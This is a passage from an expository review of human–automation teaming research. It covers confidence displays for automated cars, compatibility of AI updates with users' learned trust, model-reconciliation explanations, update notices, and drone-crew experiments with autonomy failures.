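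The drivers' other tasks explain much of the difference between these results. Kunze's drivers were searching a tablet, so they had to divide their visual attention among the tablet, the road and the heartbeat display. Seppelt and Lee's drivers were listening and talking, and their display also helped them judge the distance to the car in front, which they had to do anyway.

Similar reasoning explains why a display helped in fog in one study and did nothing in rain in the other. Seppelt and Lee's drivers were watching the road, experienced repeated failures and had been told to use cruise control only when conditions allowed, so they hardly needed a display to know that heavy rain was a problem. Kunze's drivers were busy with another task in a car that had driven faultlessly, and they kept trusting it in thick fog. An uncertainty display is likely to help most when a usually reliable system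 has given people little reason to watch it.

Those are also the conditions in which people are likely to stop looking at the display. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. They suggest displays that people can notice out of the corner of their eye. In a simulator study with 215 people, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, tested a more forceful design that interrupted the video the driver was watching, along with others, including one that put an uncertainty bar beside the video. Drivers don't have to monitor a display to notice interruptions, but they may come to resent them if the car often becomes uncertain without good cause.

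### When the confidence figure is wrong

The heartbeat display in Kunze's experiment always matched the fog because the simulator knew the true visibility. A real car has to estimate visibility and, as in the earlier fog example, may keep treating its cameras as reliable after they have lost most of their range. If the car mistook 91 metres of visibility for 701, the display would show 80 beats per minute instead of 140.

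The drivers might then do no worse than those without a heartbeat, who hardly reacted to the fog, but they might do worse if they had learned to rely on the display. Helldin's drivers looked away from the road for longer when they had the bars, which is safe only if the bars are accurate. *Uncertainty on Display*, a 2025 paper on how vehicles signal confidence to pedestrians, cites evidence that showing low confidence can reduce drivers' trust and make a system less usable. Manufacturers may therefore have a commercial reason to show high confidence.

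In one experiment, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, some with no aid, some with a display of the aircraft's status and some with a display of commands to follow. Accurate information from either display helped them handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they were using the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. The experiment tested errors in the information itself, not in a stated confidence level, but a driver who sees an unwarranted "95% confident" in thick fog faces a similar problem.

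Whether a display does more good than harm depends on how often it is right in difficult takeovers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of these takeovers end in a crash without a display. A correct display cuts this to 4%, and one that wrongly shows high confidence raises it to 14%. The gain is 6 points and the loss is 4, so the display must be right more than 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or 40%, of the time to reduce crashes overall. If a wrong display raised the crash rate to 22%, it would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

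That proportion must be calculated from the difficult moments alone, because a display that is right on 99% of journeys could still be wrong in most fog banks. Kunze's experiment gives some idea of the benefit of a correct warning but does not measure the harm from false reassurance. Researchers could measure that harm by repeating the same drive with the displayed heart held at 50 beats per minute in the thickest fog.

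## Models and experiments on communicating changes in the system

A driver who has used the same car for a year has learned roughly when to rely on its automatic braking. If a software update changes the situations in which the car makes mistakes, the driver will keep relying on it where it has become unreliable, and may be less safe even if the update made the car better overall.

### How a better system can make a worse team

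Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They describe a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, she may make wrong decisions about some of them.

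The researchers borrowed an idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Ideally, the score would cover only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. Tracking every user's beliefs is rarely practical, so the score covers all the cases the old version got right.

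In an invented set of 100 cases, the old version is right on 80. The new version is right on 72 of those 80 and on 18 of the other 20, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. The operator has learned exactly when to trust the old version, so they accept its answers on the 80 cases it gets right and work out the other 20 by hand, without mistakes.

| | Old version | New version, same habits | New version, after relearning |
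|---|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers accepted | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Errors let through | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cases worked out by hand | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The operator used to let no errors through and now lets through 8. They also still work out 20 cases by hand, although the new version would have got 18 of them right.

A compatibility score of 0.90 is close to the worst possible here. The new version makes only 10 errors in total, so even if all of them fell on cases the operator trusts, the score would be 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. The score also equals the new version's overall accuracy, so the new version is no more reliable on the cases the operator trusts than on the rest. A developer should therefore compare the score with the new version's accuracy before concluding that compatibility is high.

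### The experiment with people

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates do harm by hiring online workers to play a game. The workers labeled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

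The game set the correct labels at random, so workers could not learn to do the task themselves. They could only learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted all its answers would earn nothing on average.

Each worker saw 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin's errors stayed within the same category of objects. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the errors to a subset such as small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

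Compatible updates improved the workers' scores. With the incompatible update, workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust the updated version. Their scores then settled as they learned the new pattern.

The payments made this result more likely. Over 75 objects, a worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could earn $2.40 when Marvin was 80% accurate and $2.55 when it was 85% accurate. The update could add at most 15 cents to that worker's earnings, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and an incompatible update might do no harm where mistakes have minor consequences.

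With the same payments, the update would cut the careful operator's earnings on the 100 cases above from $3.20 to $1.60. Someone who accepted every answer would go from earning nothing to earning $2.00. After the update, relying on knowledge of the old version would therefore earn less than accepting every answer with no knowledge of the system.

Workers also saw the result of every decision immediately, which made relearning much easier than it would be in a car. A driver who wrongly trusts the car in fog usually gets no feedback, because most foggy roads have no stopped vehicle on them. On the other hand, few real systems have errors as regular as Marvin's, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learned its errors more easily when these followed a simple, consistent rule. A driver who never learned when the car fails has less knowledge that an update could make outdated.

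### Training an update to avoid new errors

Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible with earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die and whether borrowers would fail to repay, using 200 examples for each original classifier and 5,000 for its replacement. Every replacement performed better overall, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Most updates in service probably involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data, so they may be more compatible than these.

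The cause is that training normally penalises all errors alike and takes no account of what the old version did. The researchers therefore added a second penalty:

Total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ordinary penalty on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much more a new error counts than an old one. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, each gain in compatibility brought a larger loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but the simplest form of this method pushes the new version to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its successes.

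*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by tailoring updates to each user. In one test, the "users" were groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, and the best available variant improved the trade-off by about 4% for some groups and 60% for another. Some variants made it worse on average. Tailoring would also create a problem for a car maker, since two drivers of the same car model could no longer rely on each other's experience.

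Even a well-trained update usually introduces some new errors, so someone has to tell the operator about them. It is hard to decide which of the many differences between two versions are worth mentioning.

### Explaining only the differences that matter

Software that plans a robot's actions often explains a plan by setting out its own reasoning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener already believes. They propose that the machine estimate the operator's model and explain only the differences from its own model that make its plan look wrong to the operator.

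Their definition uses two models of the task. One is the machine's own, and the other is the operator's understanding of it. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, the available actions, and what each action costs, requires and changes. A plan needs explaining when it is the cheapest in the machine's model but not in the operator's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the operator's model. It is complete if, after those corrections:

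Cost of the machine's plan = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal

Every correction must agree with the machine's model, so the machine cannot offer a false one for convenience. On this account, the best explanation is the shortest complete one.

The paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. An operator who doesn't know about the danger expects three actions and sees four. If every action counts equally, the robot's plan looks one action too long.

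The operator needs to learn only that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in. With that correction, the three-action plan fails in the operator's model, and the robot's plan becomes the optimal one. The operator can then understand the plan without learning that the robot must also lower its body.

Such a short explanation can stop working when the operator learns more about the robot. If the operator learned that the robot must be crouching before it moves, but not that tucking in the arm also makes it crouch, the robot would seem to have left out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the operator learns about the robot. For Fetch, it includes both facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one. This kind seems better suited to a system whose maker will send further notices.

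In computer tests on three standard planning problems, the shortest explanations left out most of the differences between the models in two cases and almost none in the third. They contained one or two of ten differences for a planetary rover problem and four or five of five for a delivery problem. On one block-stacking problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

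A car maker could do the search before releasing an update. Suppose the driver in the fog believes the car brakes for anything its radar detects, but last week's update made it ignore radar echoes the camera has not confirmed. The update may have changed hundreds of other things, but a notice explaining why the car is holding its speed would need to mention only this change.

However, the method corrects only the operator's model, not the machine's. If the car's model wrongly gives its camera a range of 200 metres and the driver suspects the range is shorter, even a perfectly executed explanation would give the driver the wrong figure. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could argue back and change the robot's model, but their algorithms do not cover this. The method helps when the machine's model is more accurate than the operator's, which is often true for the machine's own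 rules but much less often for conditions such as fog.

### What people choose to explain

In a follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) looked at whether people explain things in this way. Student volunteers played a robot searching a damaged building. Each saw the true map, the robot's route, and a teammate's outdated map on which rubble was missing or in the wrong place. For each of 12 routes, they had to mark changes on the teammate's map to show that the route was correct and the best available.

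Twelve participants received no further instruction, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another 10 to give as little information as necessary, and they mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. The researchers suggest that the first group listed everything because the maps were small and there was no time limit. Engineers may also list every change by default when they write release notes.

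Participants largely agreed that changes to the map were necessary to explain a route, but were less sure that these changes were sufficient, and many added comments in their own words. This small study of people aged 18 to 29 tested how people give explanations, not how well they understand them. In a second study, participants received a robot's explanations and judged whether its route was the best or merely workable.

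In both studies, the researchers had drawn the two maps, so they knew exactly where the models differed. The approach's weak point is that it depends on this knowledge. The 2017 paper assumes that the machine has the operator's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the operator can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. It acknowledges that in practice a robot would have to learn the model. A driver's beliefs about a car aren't recorded anywhere, and they vary with each driver's experience.

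If the estimate is wrong, the explanation can leave out something the operator needs to know. For example, the maker might assume that drivers have read in the manual that the camera's range falls in fog. The driver in the example has not read the manual and formed their view of the car in rain and darkness. A notice that only explained a new rule about the radar would not correct the driver's mistake about the camera. The 2017 paper suggests working with several possible models of the person and narrowing them down through dialogue, but this would take time and attention that a driver may not have.

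Shortness is also a poor guide to an explanation's quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, points out that users value some explanations more than others that are equally short and equivalent in theory. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book, still describes explanation as a search for model information that makes the robot's plan seem best to the user. For someone supervising a car, being able to predict what it will do next matters more than seeing its plan as the best one.

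### When the automation changes its share of the work

The changes discussed so far affect what the system knows or how it decides. A system can also surprise its operator by taking over a task or handing one back. Operators already know about a switch they make themselves, but they have to notice one the system makes. In the fog, the driver might not realize that the car has stopped steering until it drifts.

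Leaving the switch to operators adds a decision when they are busiest and relies on them to realise that they need help. The experiments described earlier only partly settle whether it is better for the operator or the system to make the switch. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser compared their self-switching target-recognition aid only with no aid and with constant aid, so their results don't show whether operators could have chosen when to switch just as well.

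A system that reassigns tasks on its own needs to announce each change, but the announcement should probably be short, given how the army aviators in Vogl's study performed with a more detailed display.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a system that adjusts its own authority. Their scenario is an hour of planning for a military strike, in which a person and an AI weigh likely harm to civilians against military advantage. Each quantity runs on an abstract scale, and authority changes at this rate:

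Change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the result was 0.18, so the AI gained authority. Shared awareness, trust and the AI's authority all rose for about 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. Some of the work would have returned to the human planner just when the partnership was going wrong.

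The simulation had no human participants, and its outcome follows from equations and coefficients that the researchers chose. The trust equation also appears to subtract the quality of the AI's explanations, so better explanations would reduce trust, which is hard to justify. The simulation is useful mainly for illustrating the risk of a design that withdraws automation as conditions get worse, which can return work to people when they are least ready for it.

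People and machines can also learn about each other through structured practice. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot in which such practice improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Researchers who test notices about system changes should therefore measure what people do after reading them as well as what they know.

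### Updates that nobody can account for

In 2025, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley used the term *update opacity* for cases where experts cannot say why a new version of a system gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the problem lies in what users can find out and use. The maker may have no record of what changed, or may have one that users never see or that is too long or technical to use in the middle of a job. In a more extreme case, operators may not know that a function exists, as with undisclosed software in the Boeing 737 MAX.

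Their main example is a hypothetical AI system that advises hospital doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and look again. After eight months, a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the system on newer cases. The retrained system performs slightly better overall, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and changes its advice on more borderline cases.

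Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update follows the system's advice to wait before transferring a patient. The patient should have been transferred, and gets worse. The provider can prove that the system met its legal requirements throughout, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but nobody can show that this doctor had a fair chance of knowing what had changed.

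The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment if a high-risk system changes its purpose, or changes in an unplanned way that affects its compliance. Many smaller updates do not require one but still alter when a user should trust the output. Ferrario and Hatherley reject the idea of reporting every such update, because users would soon be overloaded. Stopping all updates would not work either, since the system would fit its surroundings less and less well.

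They propose a threshold. The provider lists measurable qualities of the system, such as accuracy and robustness, and records them when the system goes into service. It measures them again after each update and tells users if:

Difference between the current measurements and the original ones > threshold

The provider can calculate the difference by adding up how far each measurement has moved. For the stroke system, a banner on the doctor's screen might read "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Tapping the banner would show the details, and managers and auditors would receive a fuller log.

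The rule is sensible, but it depends heavily on what the provider measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy hardly changes, so the banner would appear only if the provider tracked recommendations by age group. In a hypothetical case, an old version is right on 80 cases out of 100, and a new one is right on 60 of those and on all of the other 20. Both are 80% accurate, so a rule based on accuracy would not trigger the banner. But compatibility is only 0.75, and an operator with perfect knowledge of the old version would miss 20 errors.

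Another difficulty is that the rule compares each update with the system as first installed, while users compare it with the system they are used to. If the provider withdrew a large update after six months and restored the original version, the difference would be zero, so nobody would be notified, even though the doctors would have to change their habits again. A provider could deal with both problems by adding the compatibility score to its measurements and calculating it against the version users last heard about.

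### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the remedies on offer, these sources report an experiment with people on only one.

| Remedy | How it would help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable behaviour | The update makes few errors where users have learned to trust the system | In the game run by Bansal and colleagues, compatible updates raised scores and incompatible ones lowered them |
| Change notice | Users learn what is different before it matters | Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of how to present it to future work |
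| Change history | Managers and investigators can trace what changed and when | Proposed by Ferrario and Hatherley, without a test |
| Planned updates | The provider settles in advance what may change | Regulators accept it as a form of control, but no test of its effect on users |

The evidence for stable behaviour is also limited, because the game compared different kinds of update but did not compare announced updates with unannounced ones. A clear notice might have prevented most of the harm, at least for a rule as simple as "Marvin now gets red circles wrong". But if the new errors are scattered among cases that look alike to the user, no notice could describe them, and only stable behaviour or extra checking would protect the user.

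The timing of a notice is likely to matter as much as its wording. A driver can hear about a new braking rule before setting off, but the stroke doctors may start a shift at any hour, so Ferrario and Hatherley prefer to put the notice on the screen where they make the decision and have users acknowledge it. Acknowledgement helps an investigator establish who received the notice, but people can tap a button without reading the notice.

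A notice can also correct an operator's false belief that the system has changed. In their position paper *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) discuss a user who tells an AI travel-booking assistant that a distant airport is acceptable if it saves $100. The user may assume that the assistant will remember this, so Long and Chilton suggest that it should tell users when it has not saved a preference. They did not test this message. A driver could make a similar mistake after braking several times at the same foggy bend, and believe that the car has learned to slow down there.

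Change histories suit people with time to study them, but even for these readers a complete record may not be enough. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) argues from case studies of teams working with AI agents that plans and records can stay the same while what they mean for the work changes. It also cites a finding that files written to give AI agents background on a project raised running costs and did not generally make the agents more successful. Because that finding concerns AI agents reading records, it is weak evidence of whether a hospital manager would benefit from one.

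Communicating planned updates would be closest to existing regulatory practice. Under the AI Act, a provider can describe future changes to a learning system at its first assessment, and those changes then don't require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar scheme for medical software, in which the maker states what it expects to change and how it will keep the changes safe. Providers write these plans for regulators, but could also use them to brief users before each release.

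Delaying an update until users have been briefed also has a drawback. In the stroke example, the provider retrained the system because the scanners had already changed. If it had waited until every doctor had heard about the update, the hospitals would have kept using a version that no longer matched their scanners.

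## Experiments with failures and unfamiliar conditions

A notice can prepare operators for a known change, but nobody foresees some failures, and operators have to detect, diagnose and work around them without warning. Much of the research on how people and machines cope with such failures together has used small crews flying simulated drones.

### Staging a surprise

Ideally, researchers would put a person and a machine into a situation new to both. This is hard to arrange because someone must program any failure that happens on cue, and real surprises are too rare to plan a study around. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* analysed four unplanned autonomy failures in a drone simulator. Four cases may show how a crew reacts, but they are too few to compare different kinds of crew.

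Many researchers instead use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, chose it because it let them introduce failures in a controlled way. The failures are new to the participants, but the person playing the machine has rehearsed them. These experiments can therefore show how people respond when a machine faces a situation it can't handle, but not how a real machine would behave in that situation.

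Only the first failure in an experiment fully surprises participants. After that, they know things can go wrong and may watch more closely, so even a new kind of failure is less of a surprise. A second failure of the same kind also partly tests what they learned from the first, since they may remember how to fix it.

However, one surprise per crew yields very little data. If 11 of 22 crews cope with their first failure, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Researchers therefore tend to inject many failures and average the results, which mixes people's response to surprise with the effect of practice.

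### Flying with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, David Grimm and colleagues ran experiments in which a crew of three flew a simulated reconnaissance drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route and sent the pilot details of each waypoint. The pilot flew the drone and agreed on its height and speed with the photographer, who took the picture and told the others whether the photo was good. Crew members communicated only by text chat.

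The long-term aim was to replace the human pilot with a "synthetic teammate", a program built on ACT-R, a software framework that models human thinking. In the first experiment, every crew had a human pilot, but the researchers told some navigators and photographers that theirs was a machine. That belief alone changed how they worked. They liked the pilot more, gave it more suggestions and reported less workload, but their crews planned less and took longer over each target. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remotely controlled ships, also notes that people perform worse when they see an artificial teammate as unable to adapt.

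The second experiment used the real program. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had a highly trained experimenter as pilot. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a master's thesis from the same research group, reports that the experimenter's crews performed best and that the other two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also set up "roadblocks", such as extra targets that appeared during a mission. Both the thesis and *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* report that the experimenter's crews dealt with more of these than the synthetic pilot's crews did.

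The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed but did not anticipate its teammates' needs. The humans seemed to do the same, and these crews relied more on requests than on volunteered information. Lematta compares this with Chiou and Lee's experiment on a simulated hospital-scheduling task, in which people shared fewer resources with a less cooperative software agent. If one member's habits can spread like this, a poor communicator can make the others communicate worse.

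The researchers also measured how much each crew's pattern of messages repeated itself. For every minute of a mission, they recorded whether each member had sent a message, then calculated the share of recurring moments that formed part of a longer repeated sequence. In sample missions, the figure was 34% for a crew with the inexperienced human, 47% for one with the expert and 52% for one with the synthetic pilot. Across all the crews, the researchers described those with the inexperienced human as unstable, those with the expert as "metastable", meaning flexible without being chaotic, and those with the synthetic pilot as rigid. They suggest that metastability helped crews adapt.

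The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The crews with the best pattern also had an expert pilot, whose skill could explain both the pattern and the performance. The gap between 47% and 52% is small, and nobody had set the ideal figure beforehand.

### Seven failures over ten missions

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 44 students to serve as navigators and photographers in 22 crews. A trained experimenter in another room played the synthetic pilot and copied its limitations, including its failure to confirm that it had understood a message. After about an hour of training, each crew flew ten 40-minute missions, four in one session and six in another a week or two later.

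The first mission had no failures. The table shows when the others occurred, according to Lematta's schedule.

| Failure | What the crew had to do | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display loses the drone's status | Send the photographer the missing readings | 2, 6, 9 |
| Pilot's display loses the drone's status | Send the pilot the missing readings | 3, 7 |
| Pilot's display loses airspeed and altitude | Send the pilot the missing readings | 4, 5, 8, 10 |
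| Pilot misunderstands all of the waypoint information | Keep sending it | 2, 6 |
| Pilot misunderstands part of the waypoint information | Keep sending it | 4, 8, 10 |
| Pilot flies on before the photographer has finished | Order it back to the target | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Cyber-attack makes the pilot fly to enemy territory | Contact the intelligence officer | 10 |

Each crew therefore met 19 failures, but only seven were the first of their kind. Over the ten missions, crews overcame more and more of the display failures. They overcame fewer of the pilot's own failures as time went on, even though they had met the same faults before. Perhaps crews checked the pilot less because it usually worked, but the experiment did not test this.

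Crews handled the cyber-attack worst. It is also the best test of novelty in the later missions, because each crew met it only once. But novelty may not fully explain why crews did worst here, since an attack that makes the pilot work against the crew is probably harder to deal with than a blank display.

Lematta looked at whether crews invented new ways of communicating when conditions changed. She counted messages whose content, sender or recipient was new for that crew, leaving out routine exchanges about targets. For example, a navigator might copy the photographer in on waypoint details that normally go only to the pilot. The average number of such messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then jumped to 45 in the tenth, when the attack came.

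This fits the idea that new failures, unlike familiar ones, prompt new kinds of exchange. But the tenth mission also had a heavier workload and three failures instead of two, and either could have produced extra messages.

The link with performance is weaker. Lematta sorted 19 of the crews into high, middle and low performers, who averaged 46, 22 and 36 new messages per mission. The high performers sent significantly more than the middle group, but not significantly more than the low performers. The difference among the groups had a p-value of 0.053, which counted as significant only because Lematta accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, given how few crews there were. Since the low performers also sent many new messages, performance presumably depends a good deal on what crews say and when.

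### What counts as recovery

The researchers counted a failure as overcome if the crew took a good photograph of the affected target. This criterion is easy to score, but a crew could meet it by repeating an instruction until it worked, without understanding what had gone wrong.

Grimm and colleagues added a measure of recovery, based on how efficiently a crew dealt with each target. A crew starts each target with 1,000 points and loses one for every second it spends within range, plus 200 if it misses the photograph. The recovery score is:

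Recovery = points on the next target − points on the target with the failure

In a made-up example, one crew scores 600 on the target with the failure and 950 on the next, a recovery of 350. A second crew scores 940 and 950, and a third scores 500 and 510. Both have a recovery of 10, even though the failure hardly affected the second crew and the third did badly throughout. Because of this ambiguity, which Grimm and colleagues acknowledge, the recovery score is useful only alongside the original scores.

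They also tracked how much the whole system changed its behaviour after a failure. Every second, the software recorded the state of 39 features of the crew's messages, the controls and the drone. The researchers then measured the variety of states within a moving window of time, using entropy:

Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of time the system spends in each state. A system that stays in one state has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among four states has an entropy of 2.

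Across two experiments, behaviour varied more during failures than in routine flight. The time crews took to reach the extremes of this reorganisation of behaviour correlated consistently with their efficiency and recovery, but less consistently with the mission score or with whether they overcame the failure. The measure could be useful in training because software could calculate it during a mission. It shows that a crew's behaviour has changed, but not whether the new behaviour is sensible.

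### Exchanging information or sharing knowledge

Cooke and her colleagues interpret these results through *interactive team cognition*, the theory that a team's thinking consists of what its members do together. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* describes the theory as treating communication and coordination as cognition, as well as overlapping knowledge. On this view, whether a crew copes with a failure depends more on the right information reaching the right person in time than on how much knowledge its members share.

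In *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that high-performing crews adapted their communication to the complexity of the failure better than other crews did. Requests for information were particularly important, although in routine work good crews tend to supply information before anyone asks. The difference is probably because people can anticipate a teammate's needs only in situations they understand, and when a failure has no apparent cause, they have to ask.

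The strongest evidence comes from *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, an experiment in which 30 crews, each with an experimenter playing the autonomous pilot, received one of three kinds of training. The first taught coordination by having the pilot demonstrate well-timed exchanges of information. The second emphasised the pilot's shortcomings so that people would know when to trust it. The third was a control.

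Crews with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the autonomous pilot's failures. They also had a higher "anticipation ratio", a measure of how much information people send before a teammate requests it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues report in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that crews in all three conditions asked for information equally often, so the higher ratio probably came from volunteering more. Training on the pilot's shortcomings kept trust steadier over time, but crews who received it performed no better than the control crews.

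People who were told that the pilot could fail kept more of their trust when it did, but they were no better at dealing with the failure. Telling operators about a system's limits may therefore not be enough. Similarly, a driver who has learned that cameras work poorly in fog may accept the car's mistake more calmly without braking any sooner.

Researchers who favour shared mental models can also explain these results. Lyons and colleagues don't answer Cooke directly, but they describe communication as how a team builds and maintains shared models. They also consider sending information before a teammate needs it a sign of good teamwork. To do that, a person must know what the teammate's job requires and when, which a shared model of the team is supposed to include.

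The drone researchers' explanations also rely on what teammates know about one another. They attribute the synthetic pilot's poor communication to its ignorance of its teammates' needs. Lematta writes that crews facing the pilot's failures or the cyber-attack benefit from an accurate mental model of how the pilot normally behaves. That makes sense, because a photographer can't tell that the pilot has left too early without knowing what it was supposed to do.

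The data can't distinguish between the two accounts. The third experiment surveyed trust, workload and how humanlike the pilot seemed, but none of its listed measures tested what crew members understood about one another's jobs. The task's design also favours interaction. Crew members could communicate only by text, and every failure in the table had to be fixed by sending someone a message, so even a crew with perfect shared knowledge would have failed every time if it sent no messages.

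The training experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, but coordination training probably also taught people what their teammates needed. The training on shortcomings covered the pilot's weaknesses, which are only one part of a shared model. A better experiment would train some crews in what each role needs, others in when to send messages, others in both and the rest in neither. It would test everyone's knowledge before the first failure, then compare how the crews handled that failure.

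Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that today's autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people. They say the systems lack enough possible responses to match the variety of the world, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and an internal alarm signal comparable to pain or pleasure.

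The argument is theoretical and depends on a demanding definition of sharing, in which both parties understand a situation in the same way. Under the narrower definition used for the driver and the car, they need only agree on things such as where the nearest vehicle is, which a machine can do without feeling pain. But Humr and colleagues may well be right about unfamiliar situations, where a system with a fixed set of responses may have none that are useful.

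The crews' experience offers limited practical lessons for a single driver. A navigator who doubts the pilot can ask the photographer what is happening, but a driver alone in the fog has nobody to ask, and most cars provide no way to check how far the system can detect objects.

### Robots that estimate their own chances

A machine could estimate its chance of success at a task and report it to the operator. The operator could then decide whether to delegate the task before it begins, instead of finding out halfway through that the machine can't do it. Brett Israelsen, Nicholas Conlon, Nisar Ahmed, Daniel Szafir and colleagues have worked on robots that report such estimates. The US defence research agency DARPA has pursued a similar aim for learning systems in a programme on competency-aware machine learning.

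A robot can make such an estimate by simulating the task many times with a model of itself and its surroundings. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse in five minutes. Its software simulates 1,000 trips, randomly varying factors such as wheel grip and obstacles. If the robot arrives in time on 920 of them, it reports a 92% chance of success.

The operator can then let the robot drive, steer it by remote control or choose another route. A figure for the whole task may be easier to act on than a set of sensor readings, because it refers to the result the operator cares about. But the figure depends on what the simulation counts as success. If the simulation checks only whether the robot arrives on time, a trip on which the robot scrapes a shelf may count as a success.

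The estimate also needs updating as conditions change. Recalculating it constantly uses computing power and could give the operator a number that keeps changing. The software can instead recalculate only when something unexpected happens. For example, the model might predict that the robot will be 5 metres along the aisle after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the robot is only 3.8 metres along, it is four standard deviations short, and the software runs the simulations again with a lower estimate of wheel grip.

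The designer has to choose how far the robot's performance must differ from the prediction to trigger a new estimate. If the threshold is too low, a bump in the floor will trigger one, and if it is too high, the operator will learn about the wet floor too late to act. The new estimate will be better only if the software changes the right assumption. If a wheel is jammed but the software changes its assumption about the floor, it may predict that the robot will recover on the next dry stretch.

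### When the estimate fails with the system

A system's estimate of its own performance can go wrong for the same reason the system does. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet from the start and the robot's true chance of success is 60%, but its model contains only dry floors. Its estimate of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulated trips and about 0.5 points with 10,000. The extra simulations make the estimate more precise, but it remains 32 points too high because they all assume a dry floor.

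Slipping reveals the wet floor to the robot, but the car's software may get no such signal in fog. If the camera has lost sight of the vehicles ahead, the software predicts an empty road and the camera shows one, so no mismatch prompts the software to update its estimate. The radar echo from the earlier example could serve as a warning, unless the software is programmed to ignore such echoes.

Tests under familiar conditions can hide this weakness. In a hypothetical example, a system runs for 10,000 hours, 200 of them in unfamiliar conditions, and can fail at most once an hour.

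| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 9,800 | 200 |
| Failure rate per hour | 1% | 50% |
| Failures | 98 | 100 |
| Share the system warns about | 90% | 20% |
| Failures without a warning | About 10 | 80 |

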